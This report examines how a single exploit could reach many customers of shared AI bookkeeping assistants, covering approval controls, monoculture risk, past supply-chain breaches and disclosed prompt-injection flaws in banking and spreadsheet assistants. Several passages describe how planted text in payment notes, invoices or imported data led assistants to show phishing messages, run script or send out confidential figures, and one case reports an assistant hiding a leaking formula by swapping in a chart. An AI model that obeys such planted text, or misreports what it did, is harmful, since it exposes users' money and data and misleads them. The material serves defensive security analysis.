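# Reusing one exploit against many AI bookkeeping assistants: reach, economics and defences

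## What AI bookkeeping assistants do and how many businesses share them

An AI bookkeeping assistant is a language model connected to a business's accounts, documents or bank. It answers questions about the books, makes entries in them or prepares payments. Intuit (the American maker of QuickBooks), Sage (British) and Xero (from New Zealand) all sell accounting software with such AI features. Ramp and BILL, both American, offer similar features in software built around paying bills.

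A small firm that subscribes to such a product shares the vendor's assistant with the vendor's other customers, meaning the businesses that use its tool. The vendor intends to keep each customer's data separate, but customers share much of the underlying system. A weakness in a common part is a shared flaw, which every customer has at the same time. Someone with an exploit, a working way to use that weakness to make the system do something it should not, might therefore try it on one customer after another. The potential harm depends first on what the assistant can do and whose approval it needs.

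### One invoice, from arrival to payment

Suppose a timber supplier emails a joinery firm a PDF invoice for $4,200. *About AP Automation*, a help page for Sage's cloud accounting system, Sage Intacct, describes what happens next. "AP" stands for accounts payable, the bills a company owes. Staff upload the invoice or forward it to an email address that Sage provides. The software identifies the supplier, reads the bill number, date, line items and amounts, adds details from the firm's stored record of that supplier, and chooses a ledger account based on how the firm coded earlier bills. It then saves a draft bill with the original invoice attached.

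The software flags a draft when it cannot match the supplier with enough confidence, in which case a person has to pick the right one. It also flags a duplicate if the same bill is already in the system. According to *Submit bills by email using AP Automation*, emailed bills appear in the list only once the analysis is complete, so the software has finished reading the supplier's text before anyone reviews the draft. The reviewer then opens the draft, compares it with the attachment, corrects any errors and finally selects "Post" or "Submit", according to *Review and post incoming bills from AP Automation*. Sage feeds the corrections back into its machine learning system to improve later predictions.

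QuickBooks works in much the same way. Intuit's *Accounts Payable automation in QuickBooks Online* describes how an uploaded bill appears under a "For review" tab with the extracted details filled in. A bill can also arrive without anyone at the receiving firm uploading or forwarding it. When a supplier uses QuickBooks too, its invoice can travel over Intuit's network, and the customer "may automatically see a bill" waiting for review, according to *How QuickBooks automatically creates bills from your vendor invoices*.

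For a bill that arrives over the network, the reviewer then chooses between "Save and close" and "Save and schedule payment". The second option records the bill and schedules the payment in one step, so one person's review of one screen covers both unless the firm has set up a separate approval. BILL's system keeps the steps further apart. A draft there doesn't trigger any approval, payment or transfer to the accounting system until someone converts it into a bill. However, users start these drafts by hand, and BILL's description of them doesn't mention AI.

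The bookkeeping tools at all of these firms normally read documents written by outsiders, and they would be useless if they couldn't.

### Four levels of authority

"Assistant" covers functions with very different powers, so it helps to sort them by what the software can do before a person has to act.

| Level | What the assistant can do | What an outsider could gain by steering it |
|---|---|---|
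| Read | Answer questions from the books and documents | A false answer, or a leak if the assistant can also send information out |
| Draft | Prepare a bill, invoice or payment that has no effect until a person accepts it | A false item in the queue for review |
| Change records | Post entries or edit stored details without a person accepting each one | False books, or false supplier details that a later payment relies on |
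| Pay | Release money | A payment to the wrong account |

A single product usually spans several levels. Sage Intacct's bill automation stops at drafting, as does the QuickBooks feature that turns suppliers' invoices into "pre-filled bills ready for your review", which Intuit lists in *Here's what's new in QuickBooks Online for August 2026* (2026). The same announcement covers invoices, estimates and payment links that a business creates through the general chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. These also need approval before they go out.

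Intuit Intelligence, the AI layer across Intuit's business products, goes further. Intuit's *A firm's guide to our updates* (2026), written for accountants, lists creating expenses and bills, connecting a bank and running payroll among the chat's tasks. Bacudo (2026), in *Intuit adds AI features to mid-market finance software*, reported that the chat requires the user's confirmation before it takes any action. According to Intuit's *What's new in QuickBooks this August*, the assistant prepares the pay run, which goes ahead only when the user approves it. The chat is still in beta and open only to admin users. This limits the number of users, but admins have the widest permissions, so their confirmation can authorise more than a clerk's could.

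At the third level, customers approve less of the assistant's work. Intuit's Books Upkeep service, for customers on the QuickBooks Advanced plan, continuously categorises and posts transactions. Intuit's experts check the results for quality, but the customer does not accept each entry. Intuit Intelligence also offers custom automations for recurring tasks it detects, and in Intuit's words the user can "say yes once". The user therefore approves later runs before seeing what they will produce. Intuit's examples are mild, such as a weekly report or a reminder about an overdue invoice, and an audit log records every run and who created or edited the automation.

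Intuit also promises that every action is "reviewable, reversible, and yours to control". That is easy to believe for a misfiled expense but much less reassuring for money that has left the bank.

None of these Intuit and Sage documents describes an assistant that can pay a supplier without a person's approval. Payroll by chat comes closest, but a person still gives final approval. The assistants are clearly moving towards more autonomy, though. In May, Intuit's management told investors in its *Third-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026) that the August products would include agents able to "complete critical workflows autonomously". Three months later, it described a future in which customers and their accountants are "simply approving financial decisions". If bookkeeping goes that way, protection will depend mostly on the approval step, and the quality of that step varies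 a great deal between firms.

Intuit's *Set up and use bill approval and payment release workflows* describes three roles that a firm using QuickBooks can give to three different people. A bill clerk can enter bills and add or edit suppliers, but cannot approve or pay bills. A bill approver can only approve. A bill payer can pay bills and edit supplier details, but cannot add bills. The firm can also set rules, for instance that every bill above $2,000 needs approval, with up to five layers of approvers in sequence. Under that rule, the joinery firm's $4,200 invoice would go to an approver before anyone recorded or paid it. A second workflow covers the release of the payment, which only admins can approve. If nobody responds to a request within 30 days, the software denies it.

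The approval workflows are optional. Customers have to build them, and only the higher plans include them. If a firm downgrades, it loses the workflows and QuickBooks rejects any payments still awaiting approval, but users can then pay bills that previously needed a second person's consent. In August 2026 Intuit began including the better controls in QuickBooks Advanced at no extra charge, which should make them available to more firms, though each firm still has to switch them on. The two workflows also cover only bills and payments. Neither requires a second person's approval for changes to a supplier's stored details, which the older kind of payment fraud usually targets.

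### Business email compromise

That older fraud is called business email compromise. A fraudster emails a firm posing as one of its executives or suppliers, sometimes from a lookalike address and sometimes from the real mailbox after breaking into it. The fraudster asks the firm to pay an invoice or says that the supplier has changed banks. If an employee believes the message and pays, the money goes to a receiving account, and the criminals try to move it on before anyone notices.

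Banks find this fraud hard to stop because an authorised employee logged in and sent the payment. The classic defences apply before the payment is sent. Someone rings the supplier on a number the firm already had, or a second employee has to sign. Both rely on the fraudster having to deceive a person, and people sometimes get suspicious.

With an assistant, software may read the false invoice before an employee does and turn it into a draft in the firm's own accounting system, where it looks much like every other draft. People tend to check less carefully when a machine is usually right (psychologists call this automation bias), and this probably affects at least some reviewers. But software also compares each new bill with earlier ones without getting tired, and Sage's duplicate and supplier-matching warnings could catch things that a busy clerk would miss. The vendors' documents include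 no measurements of which effect is larger.

An exploit against the assistant replaces at most one part of the old fraud, which is persuading the victim. The thief still needs an account to receive the money, a payment that goes through, and someone to get the money out.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The new element is indirect prompt injection, a weakness in which an outsider plants text in material the assistant reads and the assistant treats that text as an instruction. This happens because of how language models take in their input.

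A language model receives a sequence of text and produces more text. When an assistant built on one handles an invoice, the surrounding software combines the assistant vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, the text extracted from the invoice and perhaps the supplier's record into one sequence. Developers place markers between the parts and train the model to give priority to the vendor and the user, which helps. But this priority is only a learned tendency, so the model may still follow a sentence in the invoice as an instruction instead of treating it as data.

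Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so the database treats a command typed into a name field as ordinary text. Language models have no equivalent separation. The attack is "indirect" because the outsider never uses the assistant. Instead, the customer's own staff or software bring in the outsider's text during ordinary work. Researchers have disclosed flaws of this type in financial assistants.

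In indirect prompt injection, planted text changes what the assistant does, so that a request to summarise a bill might end in an altered record. This is easy to confuse with false data, such as a fraudster's account number on an invoice. An assistant that copies that number accurately has worked as designed, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction would still copy it. A payee check, which tests outside the assistant whether an account belongs to the party the firm means to pay, can catch the false account in both cases.

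Document readers also differ in how open they are to planted instructions. A component that can output only a date, a bill number and an amount has little room to follow one. Sage refers to "AI/ML" in its bill automation without naming a type of model. In Intuit's *Second-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026), management described Intuit Intelligence as built on "deterministic domain-specific models" and contrasted these with generic language models. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, which is useful in accounting but does not separate instructions from data. If it followed a planted instruction once, it would do so every time it received the same input.

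### How many businesses share a tool

Intuit publishes the most detailed figures. Its *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (25 August 2026) report 8.9 million online paying customers at the end of the fiscal year, 3 percent more than a year earlier. Businesses manage $2.7 trillion in invoices through QuickBooks each year. Online payment volume exceeded $225 billion, up 30 percent.

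These numbers don't measure the size of the target. A paying customer may never have opened an AI feature. The $2.7 trillion is the value of invoices that pass through the software, much of which customers settle elsewhere. Agents did not make the $225 billion in payments, which includes both money that customers collect from their own buyers and money they send out through Bill Pay, the QuickBooks service for paying suppliers. Supplier fraud mainly concerns the Bill Pay payments.

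Intuit did not give Bill Pay's share in these calls, but its February figures allow a rough estimate. In that quarter, total payment volume grew 29 percent, volume without Bill Pay grew 17 percent, and Bill Pay "nearly doubled". If Bill Pay made up a share *s* of the total a year earlier and exactly doubled, then 1.17(1 − *s*) + 2*s* = 1.29, which puts *s* at about 14 percent. After doubling, Bill Pay would account for about 22 percent of the new total. Applying that share to the full year gives an estimate of around $50 billion in supplier payments. Because the estimate relies on rounded growth rates and a single quarter, it is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

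Intuit said in February that over 3 million customers had used its agents at some point and that more than 85 percent of them had come back. In January its accounting agent categorised over 237 million transactions, more than half of all those categorised that month. Intuit reported in May that the agent was making recommendations on more than 50 million transactions a week, about the same pace. In August it said only that "millions" of customers use the AI features, but it reported that over 75 percent of customers of Intuit Enterprise Suite, its product for more complex businesses, use agents every month.

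The 3 million figure is about a third of the 8.9 million paying customers, but the comparison is loose because the 3 million includes anyone who had ever tried an agent. Most of the activity that Intuit quantifies is categorisation, the sorting of bank transactions under headings such as rent or fuel. An attacker who corrupted the categorisation would make the books inaccurate but would not move any money.

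The public figures for Sage are older. ITPro's *Sage wants to supercharge SMB accounting with new AI features*, an undated article apparently from 2025, reported that Sage had more than two million small and medium-sized customers and that its assistant, Sage Copilot, had 40,000 users in the UK. Two years of fast adoption could have changed the Copilot figure greatly, so it is a poor guide to exposure at the end of 2026.

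Businesses can also be linked through a shared accountant. Intuit says more than 150,000 accountants are on its Accountant Suite, where a firm can compare financial data across all its clients and ask the chat questions about them. The suite also has a beta feature that pushes updated settings templates to every linked client. Because accountants need to see many sets of books, the separation between businesses' data is relaxed for them, and an assistant working for an accountant may have access to dozens of businesses.

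Far fewer firms could therefore lose money to an exploit than subscribe to the software, and the number depends on their settings. In an invented example, a vendor has 1,000,000 customers. Of these, 300,000 use the assistant, 100,000 of those let it read supplier invoices, and 20,000 of those let a single person accept a bill and pay it in one step. A flaw in the shared invoice reader could put a false draft bill in front of at most 100,000 firms, and 20,000 of them would be one click away from paying it. If the vendor required a second approval by default for any payment to a new or changed account, the false draft could still reach 100,000 firms, but hardly any would be one click away from paying such an account.

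## What the customers of one tool have in common, and what differs

Suppose the joinery firm with the $4,200 timber invoice and a dental practice in another town use the same vendor's bookkeeping assistant. The assistant probably reads both firms' bills with the same language model and standing instructions. The firms differ mainly in how they run their own affairs, such as who approves a payment and which bank sends it.

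### Shared parts and local parts

| Shared part | What it does | Whom a weakness in it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads text and produces answers, entries or drafts | Every customer whose documents it reads, and perhaps customers of other vendors that use the same model |
| Vendor's instructions | Set the model's task and its limits | Every customer of the tool |
| Program code | Fetches records, checks permissions and carries out actions | Every customer, because this code also keeps their data apart |
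| Connectors | Link the assistant to email, banks and other software | Every customer that has switched on the link |
| Servers | Store the data and run the software | Every customer whose data are on them |
| Update channel | Delivers new versions | Every customer that receives the update |

How much a tool's customers share depends on the vendor. A vendor may give a new version to a few customers first, keep one country's data on separate servers, or use a cheaper model for its cheaper plans. An outsider usually can't tell which of these a vendor does.

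Firms differ in the permissions they give the assistant, their approval settings, login security, suppliers and bank. Any of these can stop an exploit that gets past the parts all customers share. An unexpected timber bill might pass at the joinery firm but look absurd at the dental practice. A stolen password is of little use at a firm that also requires a code from the employee's phone.

Customers can share a weakness even in settings they each control. All the QuickBooks customers that never built an approval workflow, for example, have the same gap. It also matters where a control operates. Suppose the joinery firm requires a second approval for bills above $2,000. An outsider who uses an invoice to manipulate the assistant is still subject to that rule. An intruder who controls the vendor's servers might not be, because the rule is stored there. A phone call to the supplier, or a limit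 set at the bank, would still protect the firm in both cases.

### Repeating an attack and breaching a shared part

Because the customers share a flaw, an attacker can repeat one exploit against each of them instead of finding a new one every time. The attacker still has to deliver the attack to each firm and contend with that firm's own settings. Attempts also leave traces, so the vendor may notice the early ones and fix the flaw for everyone before the later ones arrive.

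An attacker can also break into a part of the tool that serves all the customers, such as the update channel or the store of access keys. The attacker then has to succeed only once, but against a company that probably has better defences than a small business. This attack doesn't require deceiving the language model, and it may reach every customer before anyone has seen a warning.

### The M.E.Doc updates

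Attackers breached a shared part of an accounting program in Ukraine in 2017. Firms there used M.E.Doc, made by the Ukrainian company Intellect Service, to deal with the tax authorities. About 80 percent of Ukrainian companies had it, on around a million computers, according to a Reuters report in Fortune's *Petya-Infected Computers Can Spread Ransomware Simply by Sharing Networks* (2017). (A later case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), in *NotPetya*, gives a million businesses, apparently a misreading of the number of computers.)

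The security firm ESET examined all of M.E.Doc's updates from that year. Its *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) reports a backdoor (a hidden way in) in at least three of them, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. On 27 June the attackers used it to deliver NotPetya, a program that demanded a ransom but was built to destroy data. Intellect Service gave investigators from the network company Cisco access to its systems, and they found that the intruders had stolen an administrator's login and taken control of the update server. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* traces all the NotPetya installations to the update system. The attack's active phase lasted about three hours and twenty minutes, and Cisco saw no newly infected organisations outside that window.

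Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in the country. That is a large number for one morning, but far from all the program's users. If the average firm had the program on 20 computers (an invented figure), a million computers would mean 50,000 firms, and 2,000 would be 4 percent of them. The real share was probably higher, because the police could count only the firms they knew about.

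An earlier attempt seems to have failed by accident. On 18 May, three days after a tainted update, the attackers sent out a different piece of ransomware, but it infected few users. ESET hypothesises that a clean update on 17 May, which the attackers had not expected, had already removed the backdoor from most customers' machines. The backdoor also collected each firm's official registration number, so the attackers could tell users apart and could have stolen from only a few of them, which would have been harder to notice.

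The damage spread well beyond Ukraine. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts losses at nearly $1 billion for just three victims: a Pennsylvania hospital group, a FedEx subsidiary and a large American drug maker. That figure comes from an indictment, not a trial. Steinberg and colleagues cite a White House estimate of $10 billion for all victims.

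Their case study is the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. Maersk had not divided its network into separate sections, so NotPetya spread from that computer to offices worldwide and stopped work at 17 of the company's 76 ports. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and its chief executive estimated the cost at $250–300 million. The recovery depended on the one intact copy of the data that controlled access to the network, which survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there. That chance difference between offices saved Maersk at least weeks of work.

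The M.E.Doc breach is good evidence of how widely an attack can spread through one bookkeeping vendor's customers, but a poor guide to what such a breach would cost. Much of the damage came from NotPetya spreading between computers inside each company, which an assistant running on the vendor's servers would not by itself make possible. The attackers also wanted to destroy data, not steal money.

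### The fault in Sage Copilot

Customers of one tool share the system that keeps their data separate. In January 2025, that separation failed in Sage Copilot without an attack. According to an unnamed source who spoke to the technology site *The Register*, a customer who asked for a list of recent invoices got data from other customers' accounts along with their own. The customer reported it, and Sage took the assistant offline for several hours.

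Sage called this a "minor issue". Its spokesperson said Copilot had shown "unrelated business information to a very small number of customers" and that no invoices had been exposed. Landymore relays both accounts in *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records*. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a line in a list of invoices is business information even if nobody can open the invoice. But the customer's version is second-hand and Sage had an interest in playing the matter down, so it's hard to say how much leaked.

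Sage's statement did not explain the cause. Landymore treats the incident as a symptom of how difficult language models are to control, but an ordinary programming mistake would fit the facts just as well. If the surrounding code fetched the wrong firms' records and passed them to the model, the model worked correctly on data it should never have received, and a model that followed instructions more reliably would not have prevented the incident.

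IsDown's *Outage in Sage* (2025), a copy of a notice from Sage's status page, records that Copilot was unavailable in the UK and Ireland for about six hours on Monday 13 January. The notice doesn't mention leaked data, but the day and length match those of the leak. Few customers were at risk, because Copilot had been open only to early users on certain plans since December. *Sage Expands Access to Sage Copilot in the UK* (2025), published two weeks after the outage, announced a general UK release for March. With a full customer base, the same fault could have shown many more firms each other's figures. Sage could still have switched the assistant off for all of them at once, as it did in January.

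### Stolen keys at Salesloft

The August 2025 theft from users of Salesloft Drift involved the connectors between a tool and its customers' other software, which the M.E.Doc and Sage cases don't cover. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams. It holds access tokens that let it use a customer's other programs on the customer's behalf without a password. Its maker, Salesloft, confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen these tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's note to clients, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

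From 8 to 18 August the thieves used the tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales. CyberScoop reported that Google, which investigated, knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found no flaw in Salesforce's core system, and nothing in their account suggests that anyone tricked Drift's language model. The thieves combined the two ways of reaching many customers by getting valid tokens in a single breach and then going through the accounts one by one.

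The customers' own choices limited the theft. Drift could also connect to Google email accounts, and the thieves got into a very small number of those. They could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same company. This limit was consistent with least privilege, though perhaps more by luck than design. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens centrally.

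The first estimate of the reach was too low. Salesloft had indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected, but on 28 August, two days after publishing its findings, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

A bookkeeping vendor whose assistant connects to customers' banks and mailboxes holds similar keys. A thief could do only what each key permits. For example, they could use a key that only reads bank transactions to learn about a firm's private affairs, or one that can start payments to try to take its money.

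### The monoculture debate

Security researchers were arguing about shared software long before language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared Microsoft Windows to a monoculture, a crop so uniform that one disease can destroy all of it. Windows then made up 94 percent of operating system sales to American consumers. The researchers pointed out that spare machines protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack, because the same exploit works on a spare with the same flaw, and that having different kinds of machine limits the damage. They worried most about cascades, in which every infected computer attacks others, and they proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. Their publisher was a trade association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the American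 antitrust case. That is a reason to examine the proposed limit closely, but the reasoning about spares is sound regardless.

In Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Dave Aucsmith replied that airlines standardise on a few types of aircraft to save money, although a design defect could ground the whole fleet. At a public debate with Geer in 2004, Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, argued that Windows machines already differed more than people thought, and that attackers would learn to attack two systems if the market were split in half. The computer scientist Ed Felten, who described the debate in Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, agreed with both speakers. He thought monoculture was dangerous and that its critics had no convincing remedy.

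Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later had second thoughts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) pointed out that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million of the more than a billion computers it could have reached. The rest had different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings or updates. He added that experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two, and that a network with several kinds of component is open to attacks on any of them.

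Whether variety reduces risk depends on whose risk is counted. A firm that uses one vendor's assistant for bills and another's for payroll is exposed to flaws in both, so variety may well make that firm less safe. Across all firms, though, variety limits how many can be harmed at once. A business has no reason to consider that limit when choosing software, which is partly why monocultures form.

*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop held for the US Air Force in 2007, when it was planning to give all its desktop computers the same software. The participants concluded that uniformity helps against attacks on badly chosen settings, because experts can get one configuration right and use it everywhere, but makes attacks on flaws in the code worse. They believed that bad settings were the more common problem but had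 no data to confirm it. Schneider also reported a warning about software that keeps several servers separate on one machine. The servers share this software by design, so an attacker who breaks it controls all of them. Bookkeeping customers likewise share the code that keeps their data separate, so an attacker who breaks it could reach every customer's data.

The workshop's favoured remedy was automatic variation. Each copy of a program arranges its memory randomly, so an exploit that depends on the exact arrangement usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. This probably does little against indirect prompt injection, which depends on what the planted text means to the model, not on where the computer stores it.

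Hosted assistants also have less of the variety that Schneier credited with containing the Storm worm. The vendor runs the software, so customers have no firewalls or update schedules of their own to protect it. Customers still differ, mainly in their permissions, approvals, suppliers and banks. These differences may be what matters for theft, but they do much less to protect privacy. Requiring three approvers, for example, doesn't stop the assistant from showing a firm's figures to a stranger.

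### When a better shared tool gives worse results

Sharing a tool can do harm even without an attacker or a fault. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking that a vendor supplies to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the vendor's ranking, the second firm takes the next name on a list with the same mistakes, whereas its own ranking would have added an independent judgement.

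Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that losing that fresh opinion can outweigh the gain in accuracy. Their theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better people behind. Under these conditions, however accurate human judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to use no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither used it.

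The proof uses the level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm gains nothing by switching to it from its own judgement. At that level, the two hires made with the shared algorithm are worth as much in total as a first pick made by human judgement plus a second pick made by human judgement after a rival has picked with the algorithm. If the rival had also used human judgement, the second pick would have been better and the total higher.

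Bookkeeping mostly lacks the competition that drives this result. When the software codes the joinery firm's timber bill correctly, the dental practice loses nothing. Even for hiring, the size of the harm is in doubt. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and found no grave risk to overall welfare there, but left open whether the same holds in other models.

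A fresh opinion is valuable in bookkeeping too. If an outside accountant reviews the joinery firm's books with the same assistant that prepared them, the review may repeat the errors it is supposed to catch. The consultant Jamie Bykov-Brett makes a similar point in *AI makes cyber security business critical* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute. Bykov-Brett warns that anyone who compromises an AI tool or its inputs also compromises every decision based on it.

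### The same average and a different worst year

In an invented illustration of the monoculture argument, a vendor has 100,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of suffering a harmful exploit in any year. On average, 1,000 customers are affected each year, regardless of how the risk arises.

If every customer's risk is independent of the others', the yearly number stays close to that average, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31. If instead all the risk comes from one flaw that every customer shares, all 100,000 are affected in one year out of 100 and none in the other years. The table also includes a version of the 50 percent cap that Geer and colleagues proposed, with the customers divided equally between two unrelated tools.

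| Source of the risk | Average per year | Usual year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flaws | 1,000 | 1,000, give or take 31 | More than 1,200 less than once in a billion years |
| One fully shared flaw | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000, once in 100 years |
| Two tools with one flaw each | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000, about twice in 100 years |

The cap halves the size of the usual disaster and roughly doubles how often one happens. If the two tools had nothing in common, both would fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years. Tools from two vendors that built on the same language model would not meet that condition.

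The risk to customers of real tools falls somewhere between independent and fully shared, but even a small correlation makes the number of losses vary much more. If *n* customers each face a risk *p* of loss, the standard deviation of the number who suffer one is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)), where *r* is the correlation between any two customers' losses, from 0 for independent to 1 for fully shared. For 100,000 customers who each face a 1% risk, increasing *r* from 0 to 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 31 to about 995.

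A shared risk is also hard to estimate from experience. If flaws were independent, the vendor would see about 1,000 cases in the first year and could calculate the rate. But with one shared flaw, there would be about a 90 percent chance of no incidents in the first ten years. Even if the yearly risk were 5 percent, the chance of five years without an incident would be 77 percent. AI bookkeeping assistants haven't existed for long, so a clean record is still weak evidence of how bad their worst year could be.

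Local settings also limit how many customers an outsider could steal from. Suppose the shared flaw is in the function that reads suppliers' bills, and 60,000 of the 100,000 customers have switched that function on. If 30 percent of these let one person both accept and pay a bill, 18,000 remain. If 40 percent of those use a bank without a payee check, an outsider who sent false bills to every customer could take money from at most 7,200. This assumes that single-person approval and the lack of a payee check are unrelated. If every firm with single-person approval also lacked the check, the number would stay at 18,000.

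An intruder on the vendor's servers might be able to switch the function on for everyone and remove the approval settings. The bank's check would then be the only one of these three barriers left, and if 40 percent of all customers lacked it, 40,000 could lose money. If the vendor made a second approval the default and half of the careless firms kept it, the 7,200 would fall to 3,600. The 40,000 would not change, because the new approval is on the same servers that the intruder controls.

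## Weaknesses disclosed in financial assistants

Between November 2025 and August 2026, three security firms described flaws in five AI assistants that work with bank accounts or financial spreadsheets. All five were vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. The researchers staged all five attacks themselves and reported no real victims.

Two of the five products are banks' chat assistants, and three work inside spreadsheets, where many small firms keep budgets and forecasts. The five do not include QuickBooks, Sage or Xero, but they are still useful evidence about bookkeeping assistants because they read similar material from outsiders and most of them can take actions as well as answer questions.

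### Instructions inside a payment

Someone who sends a bank transfer can usually write a note saying what the money is for, and the recipient's bank keeps the note with the transaction. At Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers, the AI assistant in the banking app read these notes when an account holder asked about recent payments.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), of the security firm Blue41, reported in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that an outsider could use that line to steer the assistant. Their transfer was for two cents, though a caption in a later version of the article, Blue41's *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant*, gives one cent. When the account holder asked a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant replied with what looked like a request from the bank to log in again. This is phishing, in which a fake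 message that appears to come from a trusted sender gets people to give away their passwords. The message appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, so it would probably convince more people than an email would.

The assistant moved no money in the demonstration. A thief would have needed the account holder to ask a question that brought up the transfer, believe the answer and then hand over login details. When users of the forum Hacker News discussed the case in June, tvissers (2026), apparently Vissers, agreed in *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* that it was "not a one-click account takeover". But any question that made the assistant fetch recent transactions could bring up the transfer. Another participant pointed out that the sender of a transfer can be traced.

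Bunq already had filters against planted instructions, but they didn't block this text. Vissers and Van hamme argue that a filter that examines a payment description by itself can't predict what the assistant will later do with it.

Blue41 says it confirmed with Bunq that the bank's repair worked, but it gives no dates, so outsiders can't tell how long account holders were exposed. It also discusses remedies without saying which ones Bunq adopted. By 11 June the original article had disappeared from Blue41's site, and the later version calls Bunq only "a leading European bank".

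In August, Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) described a more serious flaw. The company, another security firm, found it in the assistant of its own business bank, which it does not name. An outsider could place text in an invoice the customer uploaded or in the reference line of a transfer. The assistant could also carry out tasks for the customer, such as adding a payee.

This time the attack took place in the customer's browser, because the bank's website displayed the assistant's answers in a way that let part of an answer run as program code. Web developers call this fault cross-site scripting and were dealing with it long before language models. The code ran as part of the bank's page with the logged-in customer's rights, so an outsider could take over the session and send the bank requests in the customer's name. Positive Security used this access only to retrieve the customer's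 email address.

According to Positive Security, an attacker who hijacked a session would only have had to pass a second login check to, for example, empty the account. The researchers did not test that check. The bank's filters blocked only some of their attempts, and the site lacked a standard rule that tells browsers where a page may load code from. One test conversation went automatically to a human support agent, but the researchers did not check whether the support staff's software had the same fault.

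The evidence for the invoice attack is stronger than for the transfer attack. An ordinary request to add the payee named in the invoice was enough to trigger the invoice attack. When testing the transfer attack, the researchers were wary of sending too many odd payments through a live bank, so they repeated some of the attack's instructions in their own question to the assistant. Their video therefore doesn't prove that an innocent question would have triggered the attack, although their summary says it could.

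The researchers reported the flaw on 13 July and had to write again two days later. The bank acknowledged the report at 14:06 that day and announced a repair at 16:34, which the researchers confirmed within the hour. The bank had at first thought that the flaw affected only the person typing into the chat, but the assistant also received text written by other people, in invoices and payment references.

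### Figures that left the spreadsheet

PromptArmor, a firm that checks the AI tools companies buy, disclosed all three spreadsheet flaws. In each demonstration, a user had a confidential financial model open and imported outside figures, such as industry growth rates. The imported data contained the outsider's text. The user then asked the assistant for ordinary help with both sets of numbers.

PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* reports that the assistant built into Ramp's Sheets AI, a spreadsheet, inserted a formula without asking the user for approval, and that the formula sent figures from the confidential financial model to an outside server. The attack required nothing more from the user after they had imported the data and asked the question. It would have exposed only confidential information, since the demonstration did not involve Ramp's payment software.

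PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026 and wrote again on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and fixed the flaw on 16 March, 25 days after the first report. Ramp said the report had arrived while the company was changing disclosure programmes.

PromptArmor had already found nearly the same flaw in Claude for Excel, an Anthropic add-in that reads and edits workbooks. *CellShock*, PromptArmor's account of the attack, dates it to 18 November 2025, when the add-in was in a private trial. Here too, text planted in imported figures led the assistant to prepare a formula that would send out confidential numbers, but Claude for Excel had to ask the user first.

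The approval request showed the label "Add visualization" and a message that Claude wanted to set a range of cells, but not the formula, which contained both the outside address and the confidential figures. A careful user could therefore have read the whole request and still approved the leak. In some runs, the assistant then wrongly concluded that the formula had failed and replaced it with an ordinary chart, so the user could not have found the leak by inspecting the sheet afterwards. Excel can warn users before a workbook connects to the internet, depending on the file and the user's settings, but no warning appeared in the demonstration.

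Six days later, on 24 November, PromptArmor tested the public version. Anthropic had added a warning that showed the full formula for anything that could contact an outside server, and had revised its documentation, which already mentioned the risk. The add-in's new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted planted instructions much better. But the repair was incomplete, because the warning did not always appear and the older model, which users could still choose, still followed planted instructions.

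PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes a weakness in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Google Sheets extension that exposed files beyond the one the user had open. Text planted in an imported sheet, or in another source connected to ChatGPT, could lead the assistant to run an attacker's program with all the permissions the user had granted the extension. In the demonstration, the program copied the financial model, followed links to other files and took 12 workbooks in total. It could also alter workbooks and display a fake login window.

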